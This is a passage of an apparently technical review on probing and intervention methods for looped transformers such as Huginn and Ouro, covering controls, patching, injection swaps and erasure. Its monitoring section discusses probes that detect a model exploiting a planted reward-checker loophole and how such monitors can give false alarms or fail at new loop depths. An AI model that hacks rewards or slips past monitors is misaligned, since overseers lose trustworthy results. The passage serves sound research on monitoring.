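It is tempting to conclude that the model learned to compute the exclusive-or. But a random nonlinear layer can make it readable too. Suppose a feed-forward layer contains a unit with arbitrary weights 1 and −2, followed by the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

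u = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

If the residual stream holds both bits and u, a linear probe can compute x₂ − x₁ + 2u.

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | Random unit u | x₂ − x₁ + 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matches the exclusive-or exactly, although the unit is untrained. Any unit of this form works, even with weights other than 1 and −2, if its two weights have opposite signs, which happens half the time when each sign is random. With ten such units, the chance that none of them works is about one in a thousand, and real feed-forward layers have thousands of units. Training the probe then finds the right combination of the bits and the random units.

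Any claim that training taught a loop to compute a feature therefore needs a comparison with an untrained loop of the same design. For ordinary transformers, *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) calls information "decodable" if a linear probe can extract it from the frozen model. It calls the information "emergent" from pretraining only if, among other evidence, the probe does better on the trained model than on a randomly initialised one with the same architecture.

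For a looped model, the cleanest comparison would keep the trained prelude and injection and randomise only the core, so that the trained and random loops receive the same e. The comparison is more informative for properties that are hard to compute. Random layers easily make the exclusive-or of two bits readable to a linear probe, but the parity of twenty bits (whether the number of ones is odd) would require far more random units. If a trained loop made that parity readable, the result would be hard to explain by chance.

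Even a large gap over the untrained loop doesn't fully establish what the state contains. In the conditional measure, the probe receives both e and h_t. If h_t contained only the product x₁x₂, the probe could take x₁ and x₂ from e and compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is their exclusive-or. The loop would then appear to have computed the exclusive-or when it had computed only the product. A separate probe on h_t alone would show whether the exclusive-or can be read from the state without e.

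### Shuffled labels and selectivity

The exclusive-or example shows that part of a probe's accuracy comes from its own training. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

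They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on real tags and 92.8 percent on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have memorised most of its answers. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, so selectivity is worth measuring for linear probes too.

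Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 percent versus 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it made individual words easier to identify. The same caution applies to probe accuracy over iterations, since the balance between injected token identity and computed content can shift with depth.

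*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they give a word like "love" a single tag, although English uses it as both noun and verb, and because the best solution to such a task is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) develops an alternative that counts the bits needed to describe the probe and the labels together, so a more complicated probe adds to the total.

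*Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of looped transformers that follow a chain of steps through a permutation, uses a simpler control that shuffles labels across examples. This is a weaker check on memorisation than Hewitt and Liang's control, which gives each word a fixed random tag, so that memorising the tags helps on held-out text. A probe trained on freely shuffled labels can usually only guess on new prompts, so selectivity amounts to accuracy above chance on the real labels.

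Shuffling labels within groups can control for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of thought would succeed when patched into another run. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One set of control probes was therefore trained on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 main probes beat these controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other. A study that pools states from several iterations could shuffle labels within each iteration.

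Selectivity can distinguish a feature encoded in the state from one the probe learned, but it can't show whether the core computed that feature or the input supplied it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property, and an injected feature meets that standard. A leak probe on a loop with no layers would score about 1.0 with real labels and 0.5 with shuffled ones, at every depth.

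### One probe for all depths, or one for each

Most depth-probing studies train a new probe on the state after each iteration. Each probe can use a different direction, so high scores at every depth show only that the feature is linearly decodable from every state. Applying the same probe to every state tests whether the feature stays along the same direction.

Suppose a carry loop has two channels and no layers, and turns its state by 90 degrees at each iteration. If the feature s is +1 or −1, the state goes from (s, 0) to (0, s) and then to (−s, 0). A probe trained on the starting state reads the first channel, so its AUROC is 1.0 at the start, 0.5 after one iteration and 0 after two. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order, so reversing its sign would recover the feature perfectly. New probes trained at each iteration would score 1.0 throughout. A reused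 probe's failure therefore shows that the encoding changed, but a linear carry can change it without any computation by the core.

If one probe works at every depth, the result is also ambiguous, because storage, re-supply and re-derivation can all keep a feature along the same direction. But it does rule out the possibility that new probes trained at each depth were finding unrelated traces of the same property.

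The reused probe should take its input from the same point in the core at every iteration. In a settled loop, each layer has its own fixed point, so a probe trained on the first layer's output may fail on the second's even when neither output changes between iterations. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that the interpretability of Huginn's hidden states depended on both the layer and the decoding method. AUROC is also safer than accuracy for this comparison, because drift in the whole state may shift all of a probe's scores together, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable but preserves the ranking.

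### Consequences for monitoring

When the prompt reveals an exploit, a developer can check the prompt instead of probing the loop. This takes less work and avoids a misleading alarm. In Fatima's study, the probes scored perfectly on the base model, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for anything. A monitor built on those probes would therefore have raised the same alarm for a model that had never learned to exploit the leak. To detect exploitation, a probe must distinguish runs in which the model uses the leak from runs in which it sees the same leak but doesn't use it.

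Sometimes the written answer already reveals the exploit. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model without a loop, trained on synthetic mathematics with a planted loophole in the reward checker. Linear probes detected the cheating almost perfectly but added almost nothing to a check of the written answer, because the model cheated by copying a value from the prompt. Subtler forms of cheating never appeared, so the experiment couldn't test whether probes would catch them.

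A probe on the loop state might still generalize better to new kinds of prompt than a filter on the input. A filter trained on one wording of a leak may miss another, whereas the model's layers might represent both wordings alike. An AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts doesn't measure this. Training both monitors on some forms of the leak and comparing them on others would test it.

Changing the number of iterations makes monitoring harder to validate. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, but warns that a developer could later increase the number of loops with little effort. A probe validated at two iterations would then need to be tested again at the new depth, along with its input baseline. If a monitor still works unchanged in a much deeper loop, it may have been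 detecting only information from the prompt.

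## Interventions that tell storage, re-supply and re-derivation apart

A probe can detect a feature in the loop state, but it can't show whether the feature was stored, re-supplied or re-derived. To find out, researchers change one possible source of the feature partway through a run, leave the others alone and check whether the feature survives. Most of these interventions have the same effect under two of the three explanations, so researchers need to combine interventions to tell all three apart.

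### Three routes to the reading position

In the prompt "Reply in German: what is the capital of France?", suppose a probe detects the requested language at the final question mark. The question mark is then the reading position, and the word "German" is the source position. In a loop with a linear carry, the state at the reading position i changes as follows:

h_(t+1)[i] = u_t[i] + R_i(u_t[1], …, u_t[i]), with u_t[j] = A h_t[j] + B e[j]

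Here h_t[j] and e[j] are the loop state and the injected vector at position j, and R_i is what the core's layers add at position i. The language can reach the question mark in three ways:

- **Through the loop state.** A h_t[i] carries over what the question mark's own state already contained.
- **Through the injection.** B e[i] adds the encoded input at the question mark. This includes the language only if the prelude has already moved it there.
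- **Through attention.** R_i can bring in the language from the source position, or from a position in between that has picked it up.

The attention route also depends on injection, because a re-read loop injects at every position. The model in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, adds the embeddings of the whole sequence to the state before each iteration. If an experimenter removed the injection only at the question mark, the "German" position would still receive its own embedding at each iteration, and the question mark could attend to that position.

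A feature counts as re-derived if the layers fetch it from another position in every iteration, even if they only copy it. If they fetch it once and it then stays in the question mark's state, the feature is stored.

Caches can add further paths for information. When a language model generates text, it saves the attention keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. A looped model produces a new set in each iteration, and Geiping and colleagues describe a way for Huginn's iterations to share a limited number of cache slots. With ten iterations and five slots, iteration 6 overwrites what iteration 1 saved, so a later token in its first iteration can attend to what an earlier token computed in its sixth. A cache can also hold keys and values computed before an intervention began, through which a supposedly removed feature could return. Wang and Reid avoided both problems by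 running their models without a cache.

### Five interventions

**Patching the loop state.** Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run, then continues the computation. An experimenter could first do a donor run, using the same prompt with "Spanish" in place of "German", and save the state at the question mark after iteration k. The experimenter then runs the German prompt, inserts the saved vector at the same position after iteration k, and continues the loop with the German prompt's injection as usual. If the state was storing the language, it should still encode "Spanish" at the question mark after the remaining iterations.

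**Changing the injection** leaves the state alone and alters e from iteration k onwards. The experimenter can swap e for the donor's, multiply it by a factor α below 1, or set it to zero. In Huginn, Wang and Reid make the change at the input of the matrix that combines the state with the injection.

Swapping the injection at only one position gives a more specific test. Swapping it at the question mark tests whether injection re-supplies the language there, and swapping it at "German" tests whether the layers fetch the language from that word. Scaling the injection is easier to misread. In a linear loop, scaling it by α shrinks a re-supplied feature to α times its usual size without changing its sign, so a probe that checks only the sign could miss even a 90 percent reduction.

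**Erasing a direction.** If a vector d of length 1 encodes the feature, the experimenter can remove its component from the state:

h ← h − (h·d)d

Setting the component to zero isn't always neutral. If German prompts typically have a component of 3 and Spanish prompts a component of 1, zero makes every prompt look more Spanish than a typical Spanish prompt. Setting the component to 2 for every prompt would remove the distinction instead.

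**Blocking attention.** Attention ablation removes chosen connections between positions. An attention head scores each visible position and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Setting the score for "German" to minus infinity makes its weight zero, and the other weights increase so that the total is still 1. To remove the connection completely, the experimenter has to do this in every head and layer of the core.

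Blocking must begin after the feature has reached the question mark, since blocking earlier could also prevent a stored feature from arriving. The feature may also reach the question mark indirectly through "capital", which might pick up the language from "German" or might already have received it in the prelude. The strictest version blocks these indirect routes too, by letting the question mark attend only to itself.

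**Switching off the layers.** The experimenter sets R to zero from iteration k onwards but keeps the carry and the injection. This stops both attention and feed-forward computation, so it also detects a feature that the layers recompute from information at the question mark's own position. The results are easiest to interpret in loops with a linear carry, such as Parcae, and harder to interpret in Ouro and Huginn, which normalise their residual streams.

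### What each explanation predicts

The table applies when the feature is present by iteration k, the intervention begins at iteration k, and the experimenter measures the feature at the reading position several iterations later.

| Intervention | Stored | Re-supplied | Re-derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the state at the reading position | Donor's value stays | Original value returns | Original value returns |
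| Swap the injection everywhere | Original value stays | Donor's value takes over | Donor's value takes over, unless the layers use older traces in the state |
| Swap the injection at the reading position only | Original value stays | Donor's value takes over | Original value stays if the layers fetch it from the source |
| Cut the injection everywhere | Stays | Fades | Fades, unless the layers use older traces in the state |
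| Erase the direction once | Stays absent | Returns | Returns |
| Block attention to other positions | Stays | Stays | Fades if the layers obtain it by attention |
| Switch off the layers | Stays if the carry alone preserves it | Stays | Fades |
| Erase once and switch off the layers | Stays absent | Returns | Stays absent |

Erasing the feature in two runs, one with the layers on and one with them off, distinguishes storage, re-supply and re-derivation. A stored feature stays absent in both runs, a re-supplied feature returns in both, and a re-derived feature returns only when the layers are on.

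Swapping the injection everywhere is a good test for storage, but it separates re-supply from re-derivation poorly. When Wang and Reid did this in Huginn, the model switched to the new prompt's answer, which is evidence against long-term storage. However, the layers could have been either copying the new input or computing from it.

A carry loop has no injection to change, so the only questions are whether a feature returns after erasure and, if it does, whether the layers recomputed it or restored it from another copy.

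A feature may depend on several routes at once. If half of it comes from injection and half from the layers, it should return to only half its usual size when the layers are off. The size of the recovery is therefore more informative than whether the feature recovers at all.

### Why recovery does not prove re-derivation

A feature that returns after being erased has not necessarily been re-derived by the loop, because the injection can re-supply it. For example, in a loop with one channel, no layers, a carry of 0.5 and an injection of s at every iteration, the state settles at 2s and returns there after it is erased. A carry of 0.5 is realistic, since it is close to the spectral radii that Blayney and colleagues measured in converted language models.

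If we set the state to zero, it reaches s (50 percent of its steady value) after one iteration, 1.5s (75 percent) after two, and 1.75s (87.5 percent) after three. A probe that checks only the sign would be right again after the first iteration.

A different loop could receive no injection of this feature but have layers that compute s from the source position and add it on each iteration. Its state would also settle at 2s and recover at the same rate. The table shows both loops' values as a percentage of the steady state.

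| Iterations after erasure | Injected feature, layers on | Injected feature, layers off | Re-derived feature, layers on | Re-derived feature, layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |

The speed of recovery doesn't distinguish re-supply from re-derivation. If each iteration carries over a fraction a of the state, the feature recovers to 1 − aⁿ of its steady value n iterations after the erasure, whether the injection or the layers supply it. Both loops need seven iterations to recover half of the feature when a is 0.9, and one iteration to recover 90 percent when a is 0.1.

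Patching in a donor's state leads to the same ambiguity. If the original state is +2 and the donor's is −2, injection of +1 brings the patched state to 0, then 1, then 1.5. After one iteration the donor's value is gone and the state is returning to its original value, again without any layers.

Recovery of a feature is evidence of re-derivation if it disappears when the experimenter disables the layers. If blocking only attention also prevents recovery, the layers were getting the feature from another position. If recovery survives the attention block, the layers were computing the feature from material at the reading position.

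### Changing one iteration of a shared block

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) formally defines patching for ordinary transformers. A patch is a list of locations, each specified by a token position and a layer, and a replacement vector for each one. The model computes everything else as usual. In a looped model, a location must also specify the iteration, because the same layer runs many times.

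Standard software doesn't distinguish between iterations of the loop. It usually relies on hooks, functions that run whenever a given layer runs and can record or overwrite its output. In a loop, a recording hook overwrites its record at each iteration and keeps only the last one, and a hook meant to patch one iteration changes them all.

Wang and Reid solve this with virtual unrolling, which treats every run of a layer as a separate virtual layer. The weights stay shared, but each hook acts only on the run assigned to it. Counting from zero, the virtual layer numbers are

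Ouro-2.6B: v = 48 × loop + layer

Huginn: v = 2 + 4 × iteration + core layer

The 48 is the number of layers in Ouro's block, and the 2 is the number of layers in Huginn's prelude. The second core layer in Huginn's eighth iteration is therefore virtual layer 2 + 4 × 7 + 1 = 31.

They also describe three faults that can corrupt results without causing an error message:

- Huginn draws a new random starting state for every run, so two runs of the same prompt differ even without an intervention. Wang and Reid fixed the random seed and checked that repeated runs matched bit for bit.
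- One way of setting Huginn's number of iterations turns off gradient tracking in all of them. Every gradient through the loop is then exactly zero.
- Gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating parts of the computation, triggers the hooks again and puts their iteration counters out of step.

The last two matter only for methods that use gradients, but the random start affects any comparison between a donor and a recipient. Wang and Reid also confirmed that each run of a layer produced different activations and that the last virtual layer reproduced the model's output.

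### Donors and measurements

A good donor prompt differs from the recipient in little besides the feature under test. Wang and Reid used pairs of equal-length prompts that differed in one word. If the donor asked for a Spanish reply to a different question, a patch would also bring in that question's topic, and the experimenter couldn't tell which difference had changed the output.

*Inside the Loop* shows how much matching the donor and recipient can matter. Its small looped models, which have no input injection, follow a chain of links from a starting node. In the main test, the donor and recipient had the same links and differed only in the starting node. In two of the three models plotted, patching after the second of eight iterations changed every answer to the donor's. In the third, this happened only when the patch came after the sixth iteration.

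In another test, the donor and recipient had different links. A model that stored its current node in a general form should have continued from the donor's node along the recipient's links. Only one of five models did this more often than chance, and in at most 19 percent of its answers. A state can therefore hold a feature in a form that works only with the rest of its own prompt, and a badly matched donor can make a stored feature look absent.

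The result also depends on which positions are patched. In the study, patching only the position just before the answer changed the first digit, but the second digit of two-digit answers followed the donor in fewer than a tenth of cases. The main test therefore also patched the position of the first answer digit.

Counting changed answers is a poor measure, since almost any damage changes them. Counting answers that match the donor's is better because it requires one particular change. A finer measure compares log-probabilities. Let M be the log-probability of a German first word minus that of a Spanish one. The share of the difference that a patch transfers is

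(M_patched − M_recipient) / (M_donor − M_recipient)

If the recipient scores 4, the donor scores −4 and the patched run scores 1, the patch has transferred 3/8 of the difference, although German is still the more likely reply.

Measurements inside the loop can also reveal effects that weaken before the output. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped models to follow a chain of relations from one entity to another. In their model without injection, they patched the state at the fifth relation using a donor with the same relations but a different starting entity. In 90.6 percent of cases, the entity at the next position changed to the one implied by the donor's state. The final answer changed to the one implied by the donor's state in 73.4 percent.

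Their other model adds the token embeddings to the state at every iteration. It holds the current entity at a delimiter at the end of the prompt, where injection supplies only the delimiter's embedding. When Liang and colleagues replaced the state there with one from another prompt, the model applied the original prompt's next relation to the other prompt's entity. If the layers had recomputed the entity from the start of the chain at each iteration, the original prompt's entity should have returned. This suggests that the model stores the entity, even though it receives the input again at every iteration.

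### Controls

An intervention can change the output just by disturbing the state, so it needs a comparison with an equally large but irrelevant change, usually a random direction of the same length. In the same model with injection, Liang and colleagues replaced a relation's state with its state from two iterations later, by which time the model had already used the relation. Accuracy on that step fell to 9.4 percent. Adding a direction that marks relations as ready for use brought accuracy back to 93.8 percent, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4 percent.

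*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses a graded version of this control in models without a loop. It replaces each successful patch with a vector of the same length and varies that vector's direction from the original to fully random, to test how precisely the direction has to match.

When Wang and Reid erased the direction of an unrelated word, all three of their models kept every correct answer. But removing ten random directions at once eliminated between 3 and 12 percent of the correct answers.

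A donor can also serve as a control. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies how ordinary language models learn a rule from examples. One of its control donors follows the same rule with different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from something other than the particular words. Another control patches an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads from outside the circuit. For attention blocking in a loop, a similar control would block the same number of connections to words unrelated to the reply language.

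### How interventions can mislead

**Unnatural states.** An intervention can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Huginn's core always received an encoded prompt in training, so if its output collapses when the injection is set to zero, the cause may be the missing feature or the unfamiliar input. Swapping in the encoding of another real prompt is safer, because damage alone would not easily produce a switch to that prompt's answer. Stronger interventions aren't necessarily better. When Wang and Reid doubled the strength of a concept swap in Ouro, its success rate fell from 38 to 7 percent.

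**Repair by later layers.** If a model restores an erased feature before it answers, the output will look normal even though the feature was needed. This is a particular problem in loops because the layers that produced the feature soon run again. Wang and Reid found such repair in Ouro after intervening in a single loop. Measuring the feature after each iteration shows when it returns, and repeating the erasure at every iteration shows whether the answer depends on it.

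Erasing one direction rarely removes every trace of a feature. If two entries of the state both hold s, setting one to zero leaves the other readable, and the layers can copy s back. The feature would then seem to be re-derived when the loop had only restored it from the other copy. The experimenter should therefore train a new probe after an erasure to check whether the feature is still readable. The result can also depend on how many directions are erased. Erasing a single concept direction in Ouro's second loop changed none of 42 correct answers, but erasing ten left only six correct.

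**Misleading subspace patches.** Patching a single direction instead of the whole vector can produce an effect through a path that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the state is (1, 0) for German and (−1, 0) for Spanish. No later layer uses the first entry. The second entry is always 0, but a positive value there would make later layers produce a German reply.

An experimenter now patches only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, using a German donor. The donor's component is larger by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) and turns the Spanish state into (0, 1). The model switches to German only because the patch activated the second entry, which never varies in normal use, so the switch doesn't show that the diagonal normally carries the language. Patching the whole state would give (1, 0), which has no effect on the reply. A subspace patch that has a much larger effect than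 the full patch is therefore suspicious.

**Gradient shortcuts.** Patching every location separately is expensive, and in a loop the number of locations also grows with the number of iterations. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate from gradients. If a is the original activation, δ the change and M the measured output, the true effect and the estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a) and Δ̂ = ∇M·δ

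The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. Suppose M(a) = tanh(3a) and the patch changes a from 1 to −1. The true effect is −1.99, but the curve is almost flat at a = 1, so the estimate is only −0.06. Here, a stored feature with a strong effect would appear to have almost no effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that attribution patching's error comes mainly from nonlinearities in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. They compute a reliability score by dividing the size of the next term in the approximation by the size of the estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, and in this example the score is about 6. They tested models without loops, such as GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In a looped model, all later iterations come after the patch, so attribution patching may be even less reliable for early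 iterations.

### Attention weights as evidence

Researchers sometimes record where attention goes instead of blocking it. Olszowiec and colleagues did this in eight looped models, using 150 prompts based on HotpotQA, a collection of questions about short texts. Each prompt contained some context, a sentence stating the answer, and then the question. They measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to the stated answer, averaged over the heads in the last layer of the loop.

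They divided this by the share the answer would get if attention were spread evenly. If the answer takes up two of 100 visible tokens, even attention gives it 2 percent, so a ratio of 2 means it receives 4 percent. LoopUS and Rec-OLMo in the table are looped models that other researchers made from the pretrained models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-2.

| Model | Type of loop | Ratio at first iteration | Ratio at last iteration |
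|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Carry | 0.12 | 1.95 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Carry | 0.12 | 1.63 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Carry | 0.33 | 1.45 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Carry | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| LoopUS | Carry | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Huginn | Re-read | 0.43 | 2.04 |
| Parcae-1.3B | Re-read | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Rec-OLMo | Re-read | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The rise in Ouro-1.4B could mean that later iterations retrieve the answer again, and the fall in LoopUS could mean that the model has already stored it. The attention weights don't establish either, because a position's contribution also depends on its value vector. A position with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing to a feature if its value vector has no component along that feature, while a position with a weight of 0.05 contributes 1 if the component is 20. Even when attention brings in the answer, later layers may not use it.

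The measurement also covers only one layer and averages over its heads. In a layer with 16 heads, one head that attends entirely to the answer produces the same average as 16 heads that each put a sixteenth of their attention on it. Parcae's ratio stays close to 1, but its earlier layers may already have fetched the answer, or its prelude may have moved the answer to the last token, where injection supplies it.

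The ratios also do not follow the type of loop. Ouro-1.4B and Huginn both end near 2, although only Huginn receives its input again. To test whether a model depends on this attention, an experimenter could block the connection from the last token to the answer after a chosen iteration and compare the effect with that of blocking an equally long, irrelevant phrase.

### What published studies have tested

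No published study appears to have run all five interventions on the same feature of a looped model. Wang and Reid changed Huginn's injection and altered or erased directions in the states of Huginn and Ouro, but they did not block attention or switch off the layers. Liang and colleagues combined state swaps with attention ablations in small models trained on synthetic tasks. *Inside the Loop* patched states only in models without injection, so it could not compare storage with re-supply. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded attention but did not block it.

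The most direct missing experiment is to erase an input feature and compare how well it recovers when the core's layers are on and when they are off. Parcae would be a good model for this because its carry is linear.

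## Huginn: cutting and swapping the injected input

When Huginn processes the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the answer "Tokyo" becomes readable within the first few iterations and stays readable until the last. The prompt doesn't contain the word, so some part of the model must have computed it. To test whether the core works out the answer early and then stores it, Wang and Reid weakened or replaced the injected input partway through the loop. Their results are evidence against long-term storage.

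### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid read Huginn's states with the Jacobian lens, a method that other researchers had developed for ordinary transformers. A language model's output head turns the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Its scores for a vector from an earlier layer are usually uninformative, because the layers in between have not yet processed that vector. The lens estimates how those layers would change the vector, applies that change, and then passes the result to the output head.

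The estimate comes from derivatives. If x is the vector at the layer of interest and y is the vector at a later target layer, the lens is the matrix

J = average of ∂y/∂x

Each entry of J gives the average change in one entry of y when one entry of x increases slightly. Wang and Reid averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. Suppose an early layer represents Tokyo in its first entry, but the output head uses the second entry to score Tokyo. If raising the first entry by 1 raises the later second entry by 0.8 on average, the lens converts an early value of 3 in the first entry into 2.4 in the second, which counts in favour of Tokyo.

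The lens ranks all 65,536 tokens in Huginn's vocabulary, so a token unrelated to the state would have a rank of about 33,000 on average. Unlike a linear probe, the lens needs no labelled examples. But it can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it detects only information that influences the target, so it would miss a stored feature that no later layer uses.

Averaging also limits how far ahead of its target the lens works. If a change raises the target for half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the average is zero even though every prompt shows an effect. In Huginn, the lens works only for the one or two iterations before its target. Wang and Reid therefore used four lenses, with targets after 4, 8 and 12 iterations and at the model's final output.

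### An answer that stays readable

Wang and Reid ran Huginn for 16 iterations, numbered 0 to 15. Tokyo ranked first at iterations 2 and 3 through the first lens, at 7 through the second, at 10 and 11 through the third, and at 14 and 15 through the last. Harder questions took longer, and the riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country produced only a weak, late signal.

Wang and Reid added a lens for the end of every remaining iteration to fill the gaps between the four windows. On a prompt about what the largest land animal eats, they counted how often words related to the answer appeared in the readings. The count was 5 in the first window and then stayed between 31 and 44 over eleven consecutive windows. With only the original four lenses, the count had seemed to rise throughout the loop because the later layers happened to be closer to their targets.

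The injection probably does not simply re-supply "Tokyo", since e enters at iteration 0 and the answer appears only at iteration 2. If the prelude had written the answer into e in a form the lens could read, the answer should have been visible from iteration 0.

### Weakening the injection

Wang and Reid multiplied the injected part of the mixture that enters Huginn's core by a factor α from iteration k onwards:

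u_t = W_h h_t + α W_e e, for t ≥ k

The interventions weakened the injected input without directly changing the state. If the state had been storing the answer since iteration 3, weakening the injection at iteration 8 or 12 should have made little difference.

At α = 0.25 or below, none of the eight prompts kept its original next token, no matter which iteration the change began at, even when it affected only the last four iterations. At α = 0.75, seven or eight of the eight prompts kept their original token.

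When Wang and Reid removed the injection completely from iteration 8 onwards, the correct answer's median rank under the lens fell from 11 at iteration 7 to 2,749 at iteration 8 and about 40,000 after that, which is no better than chance. They conclude that the answer is lost within one iteration without fresh input.

This is good evidence that the core needs e throughout the loop, but weaker evidence about what the state contains, because the core was not trained with a weakened input. If the two terms in the mixture are normally about the same size, α = 0.25 makes the state four times as large as the input. The first layer normalises the mixture before attention, so the attention receives mostly old state. The output could collapse for that reason even if the state still held the answer.

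The lens has a similar problem because Wang and Reid fitted it to ordinary runs, and its matrix of average derivatives may not apply once the injection is gone. A rank of 40,000 therefore doesn't establish that the state has lost all information about Tokyo. A linear probe trained on states from runs without injection might still find some. The wrong next tokens don't depend on the lens, but a model can produce a wrong token even when its state contains the right one.

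The sample is also small. If 30 percent of all prompts could survive the weaker injection, an experiment with eight prompts would still find no survivors about 6 percent of the time.

### Swapping in another prompt

Swapping in another real prompt's encoding keeps the injected input similar to those the model was trained on. Wang and Reid made this swap in both directions for three pairs of prompts that differed in one word. In all 30 configurations, the model gave the new prompt's answer, even when the swap came at iteration 12 and left only four iterations. The old answer faded from the lens readings within about two iterations, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

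Damage alone can't explain this result. But Wang and Reid tested only six combinations (three pairs in two directions) and repeated them with different starting points for the swap, so the 30 configurations are not independent tests.

A swap at iteration 12 is mathematically the same as running the new prompt for four iterations from the state the old prompt had produced. The core receives no iteration number, and Wang and Reid used no cache, so nothing else from the old run remains. Huginn had already learned to discard random noise, and the experiment shows that it can also discard another prompt's state, full of relevant but wrong information, within four iterations.

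However, a state that changes when the input contradicts it may still be able to store information. The swap introduces a contradiction, so it can't rule out a core that preserves an answer as long as e agrees with it. The complete cut tests what happens without a contradiction, but it gives the core an unfamiliar input, a problem the swap partly avoids.

A better test would swap in a prompt that neither confirms nor contradicts the answer, such as "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for this is". If Tokyo disappeared as quickly as before, it would be hard to argue that the loop stores the answer.

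Wang and Reid describe Huginn's state as continuously recomputed from the injected encoding, with a memory of about two iterations. They note that this matches the range of the lens, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Average derivatives also fade over long distances in the ordinary transformer they tested, and in Huginn, the effect of a state on later ones varies strongly from prompt to prompt. The lens could therefore miss information that each run still carries, so the swap is better evidence for a short memory.

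They do not claim that injection explains why Huginn's content persists while Ouro's cannot be followed across loop boundaries, because the two models differ in too many ways. They say settling this would require matched models trained with and without injection. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports such pairs, but it compares their benchmark scores rather than how long their states retain a feature.

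### Re-derivation in stages

Tokyo is a computed feature that depends on continued input, so it is best described as re-derived. But injection re-supplies the clue "sushi" at its own position in every iteration, whether or not the core uses it.

Wang and Reid changed e at every position at once and did not block any attention, so it is less clear whether the prelude or the core's attention brings the clue to the last position.

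Each iteration is also unlikely to solve the whole riddle from scratch. Starting from noise, Huginn needed three iterations before Tokyo became readable, which is twelve core-layer runs, compared with four in a single iteration. The random start may account for some of the delay, but a calculation in stages would fit the results better.

Suppose every iteration uses the clue in e to write "Japan" into the state, and uses the "Japan" left by the previous iteration to write "Tokyo". Both words are then present at every depth once the process has started, even though nothing has to last longer than one iteration. The table shows what would happen if an experimenter changed "sushi" to "croissants" at iteration 8.

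| Iteration | Clue in e | Country written | Capital written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | sushi | Japan | Tokyo |
| 8 | croissants | France | Tokyo |
| 9 | croissants | France | Paris |

The old answer persists for one iteration after the swap, and with a third stage it would persist for two. On this account, the two-iteration memory would be the time new information takes to pass through the stages, and the model would not be storing a finished answer.

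Such a process could also explain why the answer disappeared faster after the cut than after the swap. The swapped prompts differed in only one word, so the core still received the rest of the question. With no injection, it would receive neither "sushi" nor "capital city", and could not turn "Japan" into "Tokyo" even if the state still contained "Japan".

Nobody has tested this explanation on Huginn. If it is correct, changing "capital city" to "currency" should change the answer sooner than changing "sushi", because the core would use the kind of question only in the last stage.

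### Erasing concepts from the state

Wang and Reid also erased concepts from the state while leaving the injection intact. They used 28 prompts that Huginn answered correctly. At every position, they removed either the direction for the concept the question was about or the ten concept directions that best reconstructed the state at that point. They applied each erasure in the window before the final output, in the window before the end of the twelfth iteration, or in all of the last three windows.

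| Erased | Final window only | Earlier window only | All three windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept direction | 17 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Ten concept directions | 0 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 1 of 28 |

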